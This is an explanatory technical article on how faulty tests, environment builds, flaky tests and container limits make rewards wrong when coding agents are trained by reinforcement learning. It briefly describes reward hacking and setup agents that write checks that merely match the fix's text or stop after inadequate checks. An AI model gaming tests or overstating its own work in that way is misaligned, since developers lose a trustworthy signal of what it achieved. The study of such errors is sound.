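# Environment and test faults as a source of reward error in reinforcement learning for coding agents

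## How tests become rewards, and the ways a reward can be wrong

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project in a loop. The model writes a command, and a surrounding program runs it inside an isolated copy of the project and adds the output to the text the model reads before writing the next command. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set of actions: any shell command, an edit command that replaces a range of lines in a file, a few search tools, and a submit command that ends the attempt.

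Developers train coding agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward behaviour more frequent. The model being trained is called the policy, and one complete attempt at a task is a rollout. In coding, the grader is usually a set of automated tests, which are small programs that call the project's code and compare the result with an expected value. With this method, Golubev and colleagues raised the share of a standard set of tasks that a 72-billion-parameter model solved from about 20% to 39%.

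Rewarding an agent for passing tests works only as well as the tests do. A package may be missing from the machine, a test may pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code, or a test may require something the agent was never told. A correct fix can then receive no reward, and training treats it as a failure.

### What a task contains

The usual task format comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that tests language models on problems taken from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Each problem comes from a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers review and may merge. The benchmark uses only merged pull requests that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and changed the project's test files. Training collections such as SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench follow the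 same pattern on a larger scale. SWE-rebench held 21,336 tasks from about 3,400 repositories when Golubev and colleagues used it.

Each task has four parts:

- The **repository snapshot** is the project's code as it stood just before the fix.
- The **task statement** is the text that the agent receives, usually the GitHub issue.
- The **reference fix**, also known as the gold patch, is the change that the project's developers merged.
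- The **hidden tests** come from the same pull request, and the agent does not see them.

The task image is a stored container that holds the snapshot and the installed software it needs to run. In SWE-bench, a script treats changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path as the tests, and all other changes as the reference fix. The statement combines the text of the linked issues with any comments posted before work on the pull request began.

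In SWE-bench, the average issue is 195 words long, the average codebase has 438,000 lines, and the average reference fix is about 33 lines. A user wrote the issue to get help from people who already knew the project, and a developer wrote the tests to protect one particular fix from later breakage, so neither was written to test someone's coding ability.

### How the tests grade a patch

Two kinds of test count towards the grade. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must pass after the fix, so they check whether the fix solves the problem in the issue. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing, so they catch a fix that breaks something else. Every SWE-bench task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and 40% have two or more. A median of 51 additional tests per task check that existing behaviour is preserved.

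The grader of Jimenez and colleagues resets the repository to the snapshot, activates the right software environment, installs the project, adds the hidden tests, and applies the agent's patch. It then runs the test command and reads the status of each test from the log. The task counts as solved only if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test appears in the log with the status "pass". For a patch $p$, reinforcement learning takes over the same rule as its reward:

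$$R(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A test missing from the log counts as failed, and if the test command itself breaks down, the patch scores 0. The training algorithm therefore receives the same reward whether the agent misunderstood the bug or the machine lacked a library.

### From reward to update

Many of these training runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The policy attempts the same task several times, and these rollouts form a group. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ for the $G$ rollouts of a group, rollout $i$ gets the advantage

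$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes everything the model wrote in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token of the rollout receives the same value, so the sensible steps of a failed attempt go down along with the mistakes.

In a group of eight rollouts where two patches pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two passing rollouts get an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or roughly +1.73, and the other six get roughly −0.58. The update moves the policy towards whatever the two passing rollouts did differently from the rest.

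If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so Golubev and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by 0. Every advantage is then exactly 0. If all eight pass, the advantages are also 0, since each numerator is 1 − 1. *DAPO* (2025), a later variant of the method, notes that a zero advantage gives a zero policy gradient, so the rewards of such a group do not change the policy. A group whose rewards differ is called a gradient-carrying group.

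Groups without a gradient are common. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model three times on 512 tasks from SWE-Gym, with eight rollouts per group. Of the 3,840 groups, 1,475 had no gradient. In about a fifth of all groups, every reward was zero.

The formula compares rollouts with each other, so the same reward can produce a different advantage depending on the rewards of the other rollouts. One wrong reward shifts the mean, which changes the advantages of the other seven rollouts as well as its own.

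### False negatives and false positives

A reward is wrong if a correct fix goes unrewarded (a false negative) or a wrong fix is rewarded (a false positive). Both definitions need a standard of correctness independent of the tests. Zhang and colleagues define a patch as correct if it resolves the problem as the task statement describes it and breaks no existing behaviour.

Because the definition includes the phrase "as the task statement describes it", a test that requires a design the agent could not have known about is a faulty source of reward, even if it is a sound regression test. People could reasonably disagree with this, since a maintainer may have had good reasons to want that design, and the test may serve the project well. But the agent has only the statement and the repository, so its reward would depend on information it never had. Tests for details that the agent could have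 worked out from the repository, such as a naming convention, do not count as errors.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of each error. In a task from DVC, a tool for managing data files, the test uses an internal method and an internal flag that the issue doesn't mention, so a correct fix without them fails. In a task from pandas, a library for data analysis, a patch by the untrained base model ignored one of the function's options but passed every test because no test used that option. Reward hacking, where an agent passes by exploiting a weakness in the grading instead of solving the task, is one kind of false positive.

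According to the Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, false positives reinforce incorrect behaviour and false negatives penalise correct behaviour. These errors matter for oversight as well as efficiency because the reward is how the developer specifies in practice what the agent should do, and training follows that specification even where it is wrong. The Qwen Team describes every such grader as a proxy for human intent, "never the intent itself".

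Developers can't count on the training curve to reveal that a reward is wrong, because the same tests produce the curve. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during a large training run, even though they had audited the environments before launch.

### What the admission check proves

Builders of task collections check the tests before they admit a task. They run the hidden tests on the original code and again with the reference fix in place, and at least one test must go from fail to pass. Jimenez and colleagues report that their validation runs generally removed about half of the candidate tasks.

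The check confirms that the reference fix earns a reward of 1 and an empty patch earns 0. It doesn't cover any other patch, including the ones an agent will write, so a correct fix that differs from the reference may still fail the tests, and a wrong one may pass.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this gap to how tasks are assembled. The issue, the tests and the reference fix are supposed to describe the same change, but nothing in the construction guarantees that they do. People who write tests for a pull request already have the fix, so they tend to write tests that catch the bug if it returns, with little thought for the wrong patches someone else might submit. Of 21,099 candidate tasks from three public collections, 17,861 passed an execution-based admission check. On 5,351 of those, about 30%, a plausible but wrong patch written from the issue alone still earned the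 full reward. Other tests had the opposite fault and required behaviour the issue never mentions.

Jimenez and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and excluded tasks whose tests call functions or classes that the reference fix introduces, because nobody can guess an arbitrary name. They detected such tasks by looking for import and attribute errors in the log of the first run. This check misses a test that expects a particular sentence in an error message, because such a test fails on the original code in the ordinary way, without an import or attribute error.

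The check also shows only that the tests behaved properly on one machine on one occasion, whereas training may run them thousands of times, later and on other machines.

### One task with three faults

An invented task based on a real bug illustrates these gaps. A small Python library reads birthdays written as day and month and crashes on "29/02". As the blog post *Python* (2026) explains, Python's standard date parser fills in the year 1900 when the text gives none, and 1900 was not a leap year. The task statement reads: "Birthdays on 29 February crash the parser. They should work like any other date. Impossible dates such as 31/02 should still raise a ValueError." A ValueError is Python's standard signal for an unacceptable input.

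The agent adds a leap year, 2000, to the text before parsing and discards the year afterwards, which the blog post also recommends. The parser now accepts 29 February and still raises a ValueError for 31 February. The fix is correct according to the statement, but it scores 0. Any one of three separate faults would be enough to cause that score.

**Building the environment.** One pass-to-pass test reads a birthday with a time attached, in the Paris time zone. Python has no time-zone data of its own. According to the *zoneinfo* page of the Python documentation, it looks for the operating system's copy, then for a package named tzdata, and raises an error for every time-zone request if it finds neither. If the builder ran the admission check on an image with the data and later rebuilt the image on a slimmer system without it, the test would fail for every patch, including the reference fix,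 and no rollout on this task could receive a reward.

If the time-zone data package had been missing from the start, it could have caused a false positive instead of a false negative. The test would have failed both before and after the reference fix, so SWE-bench's procedure would have excluded it from grading. An agent could then have broken the time-zone handling and still received the reward.

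**Running the tests.** A flaky test can pass or fail on the same code. For example, a fail-to-pass test checks that the library returns 29 February 2024 as the next 29 February on or after the current date. This was correct when the builder admitted the task in January 2024. A patch graded at 23:50 on 29 February 2024 passes, but the same patch fails at 00:10 the next day because the library now correctly returns 29 February 2028. A slow machine or a dropped network connection can also make a test flaky, and may affect only some rollouts in a group.

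**Formulating the task.** The last test feeds the parser "31/02" and requires the error message "31 is not a valid day for February", which is the wording in the reference fix. The statement requires only a ValueError, and the agent's patch raises one with Python's own message, "day is out of range for month". The test is mis-specified because it requires wording that the agent could not have learned from the statement or the repository. A rollout that happens to produce the expected message still passes, so the reward can separate correct fixes by their phrasing.

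Real tasks contain the same fault. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a task from the web framework Django that asks the agent to mark a template filter as deprecated. The test checks the exact text of the deprecation warning, which the task description does not give. Human annotators judged the tests inadequate for that reason.

The three sources differ in what someone would have to change for a correct fix to pass: the image, the conditions of the test run, or the wording of the statement and the tests. This distinction also helps classify cases that look mixed. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports a task in which the agent had to connect a web server to a supplied upload service. The service accepts files only as a form field, but the final test sends the raw file contents and expects the upload to succeed. The agent passed three of the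 four tests and received a reward of 0. The task's formulation is at fault, because the service and the test contradict each other. Although the service came with the environment, no package was missing, and a second run would have ended the same way.

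## Building the environment automatically, and what goes wrong

A task cannot give any reward until its tests run, and running them requires installing an unfamiliar project, often at a commit several years old. Installing the 12 projects in SWE-bench took a lot of manual work. Reinforcement learning needs tasks from thousands of projects, so developers have automated the installation, increasingly with language-model agents. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such agents to build 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories.

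Any step of an automated build can fail. A failure that stops the build keeps the task out of the collection, which wastes computing time and narrows the range of projects but doesn't make any reward wrong. If the build finishes with something missing, the task can give wrong rewards for as long as it stays in use.

### From a commit to an installed project

The builder starts from a merged pull request and checks out the commit just before it. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps for projects in 20 languages. An agent works out how to install each repository once, on the snapshot of its most recent task, and the pipeline reuses those instructions for all the repository's older tasks, which saves many agent runs. But the tasks go back to 2014, and an old snapshot may need an older compiler or package release. The pipeline drops a task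 if none of its tests run, but can keep one with a partly broken test suite if most of the tests run.

The next choice is the language version. Builders keep base images, which are containers with an operating system, one version of the language and common tools. Badertdinov and colleagues have a separate image for each of Java 11, 17 and 21. In *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads the project's configuration files and picks a base image. For Python, it picks a version between 3.6 and 3.14.

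The builder then installs the project's dependencies. *PIPER* (Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2025) examined setup scripts that GPT-4o wrote for 40 repositories. Syntax errors (10% of repositories) and version conflicts (7.5%) stopped the script with an error. The most common faults were missing packages, and a script with this fault still runs to the end and looks successful. In 25% of repositories, the script left out packages that the code imports but the configuration files do not list, and in 22.5% it left out optional development packages, such as those the tests need.

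Some dependencies are outside the language's package system. *DeployBench* (2026) cites system libraries and graphics drivers, along with Python packages, as reasons setup remains a bottleneck. A Python package that needs a missing system library may install without an error and fail only when a test loads it.

### Package versions that drift

Many projects list a package with no version, or with only a minimum version. The installer then fetches the newest release available that day, so code from 2019 may run against packages from 2026. Pinning means recording the exact version of each package so that every later installation is the same.

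Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, measured this drift on about 1,000 failed builds at LinkedIn. They found that 40% of the fixes that had once worked no longer built, so an agent that submitted one of them again would receive no reward. Drift also caused 1% of the earlier failures to build without a fix, and they removed these because an agent could have earned the reward by doing nothing. Pinning the packages and switching off automatic updates recovered about 20% of the failed fixes. Dependencies caused 81% of all the errors in this dataset, so drift probably broke a larger share of fixes there than it would among ordinary bug fixes.

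A stored image protects a task from drift because it contains the installed packages. Badertdinov and colleagues put everything into the image so that the tests run without downloads. They published images for about 32,000 tasks, but only installation instructions for another 120,000. If those instructions don't pin package versions, an environment built from them later may contain different versions.

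A setup agent tries many commands before one works, and the container keeps the side effects of all of them. If the builder saves only the commands that seemed to matter, those commands may depend on a file left behind by an abandoned attempt. *HerAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes each accepted fix back into the setup recipe and replays the recipe from a clean start. Badertdinov and colleagues also rerun the installation and the tests after the agent has finished. Li and colleagues instead save the agent's container, including the side effects, as the task image.

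### Rebuilding, running and reading the tests

In languages such as C and C++, the tests run a compiled program, so an edit has no effect until someone recompiles the code. The setup agent of Badertdinov and colleagues therefore adds a rebuild step between applying the patch and running the tests. Without that step, the reference fix would have no effect, and the task would fail its admission check.

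A rebuild step that works only for some patches is harder to notice. Li and colleagues define the requirement formally. Let $B$ be the base image, $P$ the list of build commands, and $\delta(B, P)$ the state of the container after they have run. The build of repository $R$ succeeds if the check $\varepsilon(R, \delta(B, P))$ returns 0, the usual signal for success. The rebuild commands $P_R$ are the part of $P$ that must run again after an edit, and they have to satisfy

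$$\varepsilon(R', \delta(B', P_R)) = 0$$

for any updated repository $R'$, where $B'$ is the container with the edited code. But a builder can try $P_R$ only on the code it has, which is the snapshot and the reference fix. Suppose $P_R$ recompiles just the component that the reference fix changed. An agent that correctly fixes the bug in a different component then scores 0, because the tests run the old version of that component.

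The builder also needs a command that runs the tests. Badertdinov and colleagues tell their agent to find one that covers the whole suite, prints the name and result of every test, and ignores results cached from earlier runs. A small program called a log parser then turns the output into a list of tests marked as passed, failed or skipped. Since test tools format their output in many ways, a language model writes a parser for each repository from sample logs, and gets up to five more attempts if the parser fails on other logs.

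A faulty parser can cause a wrong patch to be rewarded or a correct one to be rejected. If the parser misses a test in every log, that test never counts, and a patch that breaks the behaviour it covers can still earn the reward. If a test's printed name changes from run to run, the grader can't find the old name, and under SWE-bench's rule a missing test counts as failed. Badertdinov and colleagues found unstable test names and ordering in Scala and related languages, and switched to structured report files where the test tool could produce them.

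Chen and colleagues avoid parsing by having their agent write a script that returns 0 if the bug is fixed and another number if it isn't. But the agent can write a script that searches the source files for the text of the reference fix and never runs the project. Such a script would reward a wrong patch that contains the expected text and reject a correct patch with different wording. The usual admission check would still accept it, because it returns a nonzero number before the reference fix and 0 after it. Chen and colleagues therefore had a language model read each script during the build and reject those that only matched text. When Claude Opus 4.5 built the environments, 85.0% of 320 pull requests ended with a script that distinguished the buggy code from the fixed code, but only 77.8% had one that also ran the code.

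### Faults that the before-and-after run cannot show

After the before-and-after run, the builder stores the image with the list of tests that will count. It leaves out any test that fails both times, as happened with the missing time-zone data in the birthday example. A build fault that breaks every fail-to-pass test removes the task, while a fault that breaks only other tests shortens the list of pass-to-pass tests without warning. In an invented project with 400 tests, a missing package prevents 360 of them from loading. The other 40 run, one of them goes from fail to pass, and the builder admits the task with one fail-to-pass test and 39 pass-to-pass tests. The reference fix correctly earns the reward, but any other patch that passes those 40 tests earns it too, even if it breaks something that only the other 360 would have caught.

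How likely this is depends on what the builder accepts as a finished setup. EnvBench, a benchmark for setup agents, uses Pyright, a tool that inspects Python code without running it, to look for imports it can't resolve. This kind of static check can pass setups that don't work. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports that in tests of a setup system called SetupX, 90% of repositories passed the static check, but only 38% passed when the packages were imported inside the container. *EnvPilot* (2026) makes the same objection to EnvBench and requires an agent to run at least one of the project's own test suites.

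Another setup system, Repo2Run, originally counted a build as successful if all the test functions could be imported. Li and colleagues call this too lax, and a test can indeed load and then fail. Their system requires most tests to pass, including those for the project's core functions. When people inspected 100 builds that had met this standard, they found two incomplete ones, both of which a later step had caught. With a sample of 100, the true share of incomplete builds could be as high as about 7%.

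Li and colleagues also count a test as fail-to-pass if it did not run before the fix and passed afterwards. This is reasonable because a new test often can't load on the old code. But the rule would also include a test that failed to run the first time for an unrelated reason, such as a timeout.

### Fixed recipes and setup agents

A fixed recipe looks for each repository's standard configuration file, installs what the file lists, and runs the standard test tool. This costs almost nothing and suits projects that follow the conventions. But Li and colleagues found that about a third of the repositories that seemed to need only a single command still had build or test errors, and that it was hard to predict which ones would. They gave every repository to an agent instead, at an average cost of $1.70 per task.

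Badertdinov and colleagues compared the two approaches on 103 tasks, each from a different repository, in ten languages. In the non-interactive version, a model read a fixed list of files, wrote the installation and test commands, and revised them using the error logs. In the interactive version, the model worked in a shell, where it could explore the repository, try a command and react to the result. A setup counted as successful only if it produced exactly the same fail-to-pass tests as a manual setup the team had verified.

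The non-interactive version succeeded on 12.1% of repositories with one attempt and 15.7% with ten. The best interactive agent reached 27.1% with one attempt and 62.7% with ten. An interactive agent with a 30-billion-parameter model reached 17.4% in one attempt, ahead of the non-interactive version with a 480-billion-parameter model, so model size does not explain the gap. Extra attempts hardly helped the non-interactive version, probably because it read the same files each time and repeated its mistakes.

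The figure for ten attempts applies only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. The experiment had manual setups for comparison, but a new repository has none. For their own collection, Badertdinov and colleagues made one attempt per repository to save money, and it succeeded for about 20% of repositories.

Success rates for automatic setup were low in 2025. Kovrigin and colleagues cite 31% of Python repositories for the original SWE-rebench, and a best result of 22 out of 329 on the Python part of EnvBench, which focuses on hard repositories. Most of the 2026 figures are much higher, including those in *DockSmith* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which presents a 30-billion-parameter model trained specifically to build environments.

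| Builder (2026) | Tried on | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive agent of Badertdinov and colleagues, one attempt | 103 repositories, 10 languages | Same fail-to-pass tests as a manual setup | 27.1% |
| DockSmith, from Zhang and colleagues | Multi-Docker-Eval benchmark, 9 languages | Tests go from fail to pass | 39.7% |
| SWE-Universe, from Chen and colleagues | 320 pull requests, 8 language groups | Script runs the code, fails before the fix and passes after it | 78.4% |
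| RepoLaunch, from Li and colleagues | 152 tasks, 8 languages | The project's existing tests run | 79.6% |
| RepoLaunch with Claude Sonnet 5 | Same 152 tasks | Same | 90.8% |
| SetupX, as reported in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* | 100 Python repositories from EnvBench | Pass under independent verification | 92% |

These rates can't be used to rank the systems, because the repositories, the models and the definitions of success all differ. RepoLaunch's result with a stronger model does show that the task gets easier as models improve. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, reached 73% on the same 100 repositories as SetupX. Feedback during the build also helps. Chen and colleagues let their agent test its script before and after the reference fix and try again if it failed, which raised success on a held-out set of pull requests from 82.6% to 94%. Their rate in full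 production was 75.9%.

None of the definitions in the table requires the full list of pass-to-pass tests to match that of a complete installation. Even the strict comparison used by Badertdinov and colleagues covers only fail-to-pass tests, so a builder could score 100% on it and still lose most of a project's regression tests.

Agents are also poor judges of their own work. DockSmith submitted a setup for 58.3% of tasks, but only 39.7% of tasks ended with a working one, so about a third of its submissions were faulty. In 102 of the 181 failures in *DeployBench*, the agent stopped too early, after checks that did not cover the real task. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, planted errors in the installation instructions of 323 repositories. The agents could often find an error but had trouble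 turning the feedback into a working repair.

### Published tasks that fail when someone else runs them

The execution-based check that Liu and colleagues ran on 21,099 published tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE used no language model. It rejected 3,238 of them, or 15.3%, for these reasons:

- In 1,652 tasks, the reference fix did not make the required tests pass.
- 583 tasks gave no reliable measurement, mostly because the tests did not run or load.
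- 391 had no usable fail-to-pass test, for example because the listed tests already passed on the original code.
- 310 came without an image.
- 176 used a test tool other than pytest, the usual one for Python, and the checking program recorded nothing for them.
- In 126, the reference fix could not be applied to the code.

Not all of these tasks are defective. Liu and colleagues treat the 583 as failures of measurement, and the 176 reflect a limit of their checking program. That leaves 2,479 tasks, or about 12%, with a more definite fault. The largest group, of 1,652 tasks, matters most for training because an agent that exactly reproduced the developers' fix would have received a reward of 0.

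The share of rejected tasks was 2.5% for R2E-Gym, 17.2% for Scale-SWE and 19.4% for SWE-rebench V2. All three collections had already applied their own before-and-after checks, so either something had changed since then or the new grading program ran the tests differently. The counts do not separate these causes, but either would give an agent in training the same wrong reward.

Some builders therefore test the finished task under the conditions of training. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes tasks from source code alone. An agent removes a working feature from a project, and the task is to write it again. Another agent installs the dependencies and deletes leftovers that could reveal the removed code, such as compiled copies. Each task then runs in six fresh containers with the settings used in training. The two runs without the feature must fail, and the four with the original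 code must pass. Repeating the runs also screens for unstable tests.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection checks each task before and after the reference change, then runs through the whole grading process. It submits a patch as an agent would, extracts it, applies it in a separate container and grades it there. This can expose a memory limit or a blocked connection that did not exist on the machine where the task was built.

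### How ease of building shapes the training set

Tasks that fail to build cause no wrong rewards, but they don't drop out at random. Badertdinov and colleagues started with 29.5 million pull requests from about 145,000 repositories. Of these, 8.6 million included tests, and about 806,000 of those were also linked to an issue. To limit how many repositories they had to set up, they then required those in the major languages to have at least 25 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and 15 closed issues. This kept about a fifth of the repositories and four fifths of the tasks. Of the 21,692 repositories that remained, 4,006 yielded a working task. DockSmith's training data came only from projects with at least 500 stars and 200 forks (copies that other developers make to work on).

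Technical limits exclude other kinds of project. The pipeline of Badertdinov and colleagues handles only software that fits into a single container, which rules out systems that need several services or an external database. Li and colleagues stopped any command after 30 minutes, and timeouts and memory shortages were among their main causes of failure. They expect more time and hardware would solve most of these cases. For reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues kept only problems whose initial build took under 100 seconds.

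Success rates also vary by programming language. The specialised model of Chen and colleagues succeeded on 85.4% of Python pull requests and 57.5% of those in C and C++. From equal numbers of candidates, it would produce about three Python tasks for every two in C or C++. DockSmith's results varied more, with 63.3% for Go, 19.0% for Java and 15.6% for C++. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how standardised each language's tools are.

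A policy trained on such a collection practises mostly on popular projects that install conventionally and run their tests quickly. Its training reward is weak evidence of how it would perform on a slow C++ system with three services. Zhu and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the difference can matter. Reinforcement learning in their simplified environment raised success on test problems there from 17% to 24%, but brought only marginal gains in the full pipeline, which resembled actual use. The two environments differed in more than build time, so the result does not isolate the effect of selection.

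Making more attempts at each repository would reduce the skew. In the experiment with 103 repositories, the best agent set up more than twice as many with ten attempts as with one, so allowing only one attempt leaves out many projects that are hard but possible to build.

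## Faults while the tests run: unstable tests, containers and networks

Even if a task builds correctly and passes its admission check, two identical patches can receive different rewards, because test results depend on the clock, the machine, the network and chance as well as on the patch. A developer can investigate a strange test failure or rerun the test, but a training algorithm uses whatever reward it gets.

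### What makes a test flaky

For *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021) ran the tests of 22,352 Python projects 400 times each, half in a fixed order and half in random order. Of 876,186 tests, 7,571 (0.86%) were flaky, meaning they passed at least once and failed at least once on the same code. The examples in this table come from their study.

| Cause | Why the result changes | Example |
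|---|---|---|
| Time | The test reads the real clock | A test requires the next run of a five-minute job to be at least a second away, and fails just before a run is due |
| Randomness | The test uses random numbers without a fixed seed | A test shuffles a deck of cards and requires a different card on top |
| Unordered data | The program returns items in no fixed order | A test requires the file list "a.txt, b.txt" and sometimes gets "b.txt, a.txt" |
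| Waiting | The test checks a result before background work has finished | A test allows 0.01 seconds for a function to respond |
| Network | The test contacts an outside service | A map service takes longer than ten seconds to answer |
| Time limit | The code sometimes runs too slowly | A test takes 201.15 milliseconds with a limit of 200 |

Python's sets are a common source of unordered data. Since version 3.3, Python has seeded its hash function at random for security, so a set of strings can list its elements in a different order each time the program starts. Concurrency can also make a test flaky when several threads interact unsafely, according to *Do Automatic Test Generation Tools Generate Flaky Tests? (2023)*. For example, two threads may update the same value, and the result depends on which one finishes last.

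Test order was the most common cause in Python, accounting for 59% of the flaky tests. Usually an earlier test had changed something that a later one relied on. Less often, a test needed an earlier one to prepare something, such as a database connection, and failed when it ran alone.

A grader that always runs the same tests in the same order avoids most problems with order-dependent tests. But if the builder ran the whole suite when admitting the task and the grader runs only some of the tests, a test that relies on setup from one the grader skips will fail for every patch. If the grader instead runs every test it finds in the project, a test file that the agent added may disturb the tests that run after it.

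Infrastructure failures, such as a package that did not install, caused another 28% of the flaky tests. Gruber and colleagues examined 100 of the remaining 952 flaky tests by hand and traced 42 of those to the network and 37 to randomness.

The most common causes of flaky tests differ between languages. In *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in JavaScript (2022)*, 20.7% of cases come from concurrency, 19.6% from waiting and 12.6% from the network. *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub (2025)* attributes 33.9% of 53 tests to waiting and 24.5% to concurrency. Both studies looked at tests that developers had already repaired, while Gruber and colleagues searched for flaky tests by running them, so part of the difference may come from how the tests were found. Still, a check that shuffles the test order and changes the random seeds will probably catch more flaky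 tests in Python than in Rust or JavaScript, where timing is a more common cause.

Mature projects were also more likely to have flaky tests, probably because they have more tests. At least one flaky test appeared in 5.3% of projects marked as stable and 3.4% of early-stage projects. Training collections favour popular, well-tested projects, so they are likely to include many with flaky tests.

### How much repeated runs can catch

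The obvious safeguard is to run the reference fix several times before admitting a task, and to discard the task if the results differ. Suppose a test fails on correct code with probability $f$, independently each time. It passes all $n$ validation runs with probability

$$(1-f)^n$$

A test that fails 5% of the time passes three runs in a row with probability 0.95³, or 0.857, so a three-run screen misses about six out of seven such tests. With the four reference runs that Ye and colleagues use, the probability of missing one is 0.815. Catching one with 95% probability would take 59 runs.

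Many flaky tests fail less often than that. Gruber and colleagues calculate the probability of seeing both a pass and a failure within $n$ runs. For a test that is never skipped, their formula reduces to

$$U(n) = 1 - (1-f)^n - f^n$$

They estimate that it takes about 170 runs to rule out, with 95% confidence, flakiness from causes other than test order. If runs are independent, a test that fails in about 1.7% of them has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 170 runs.

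Rare failures add up because a patch earns the reward only if every test passes. With $m$ independent tests that each fail with probability $f$, the grader rejects a correct patch with probability

$$1 - (1-f)^m$$

If a task has a hundred tests that each fail 0.1% of the time, they reject 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, of correct patches. With 51 tests, the median number of additional tests in SWE-bench, they reject about 5%. Screening the hundred-test task by running its tests three times would still admit it 74% of the time. Real tests often fail together because they share a cause, such as the same outside service, which makes the rejection rate lower than the formula gives.

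In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) screened tasks from two training collections by running each task's reference fix in three separate sandboxes, with different random seeds and shuffled test orders. They kept a task only if all three runs gave identical results. This removed 166 of 2,438 SWE-Gym tasks (6.8%) and 9.4% of the SWE-rebench candidates. Most of the discarded SWE-Gym tasks had tests that depended on set order, hash randomisation or time-zone conversion.

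These percentages could understate or overstate how common unstable rewards are. Three runs miss most tests that fail only occasionally, and if all three take place on the same afternoon, they can't expose a test that will start failing next month, like the leap-day test in the birthday example. Shuffling can make the percentages too high because it also removes tasks whose tests would have been stable in the grader's fixed order.

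Some developers instead rerun a failed test until it passes. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a training pipeline that retries a failed run of the reference fix up to ten times. If one pass is enough for admission, a task whose tests fail the reference fix half the time is admitted with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. Retries keep a brief outage from excluding good tasks, but they also admit the unstable tasks that a screen should remove.

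### Containers, time limits and memory

The formulas above assume that each run is independent, and infrastructure failures break that assumption. Gruber and colleagues noticed that these failures came in batches, with every run on one machine failing for a while. They therefore split the 200 fixed-order runs into ten blocks of 20, each run on a single machine and hours apart from the others. If a test's result changed between blocks but never within one, they attributed the flakiness to the infrastructure. For such a fault, three consecutive validation runs on a healthy machine provide little more evidence than one.

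In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model with three different agent programs on the same container system. Timeouts and setup failures ended 2.4% of rollouts with OpenHands, 6.4% with OpenCode and 7.1% with Claude Code. The team masked these rollouts, so they had no weight in the update. If failures were independent and occurred at the 7.1% rate, about 45% of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one.

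Time limits are hard to set because grading times vary widely. In 3,699 rollouts with OpenHands, grading took a median of 4.1 seconds, but the slowest 1% took more than 15 minutes. A ten-minute limit would have cut off more than 1% of gradings. A timeout also doesn't show whether the machine was slow or the patch had an endless loop, and only the loop is the agent's fault.

A setup failure can also look like a collapse in the agent's ability. Du and colleagues describe a run in which the validation reward fell from 0.556 to 0.150. Only 60 of 172 rollouts had reached the tests, and the team traced the fall to task setup. Losing the other 112 rollouts would have lowered the reward to about 0.19 even if the policy had not changed.

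Heavy load makes timeouts more frequent. In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 128 environments at once and stopped any agent command that ran longer than 60 seconds. Ordinary containers averaged between 0.83 and 0.93 timeouts per rollout, while a lighter sandbox that needs no container averaged between 0.31 and 0.39. Unpacking many environments at once can also overload the disk, so *SWE-MiniSandbox* limits how many may unpack at the same time.

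The extra timeouts had no visible effect on the trained models. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 12.4% on SWE-bench Verified after training in containers and 11.8% after training in the lighter sandbox. But with scores this low, the comparison could easily miss a small effect.

Memory and processor limits can also change the results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points (p < 0.01) between the most and least generous setups on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. According to ZenML's summary of the study, the evaluation system treated each task's listed resources as both a guaranteed amount and a hard limit. With no room above that amount, a brief spike in memory use can end an attempt.

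Those 6 points may not all come from spurious failures, because more memory also lets an agent install larger packages or run a more demanding solution. The limit is therefore partly a feature of the task. The Terminal-Bench team now runs each task with far more resources than it should need, then picks a realistic limit that leaves the scores unchanged. Version 4.0, which uses this method, has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

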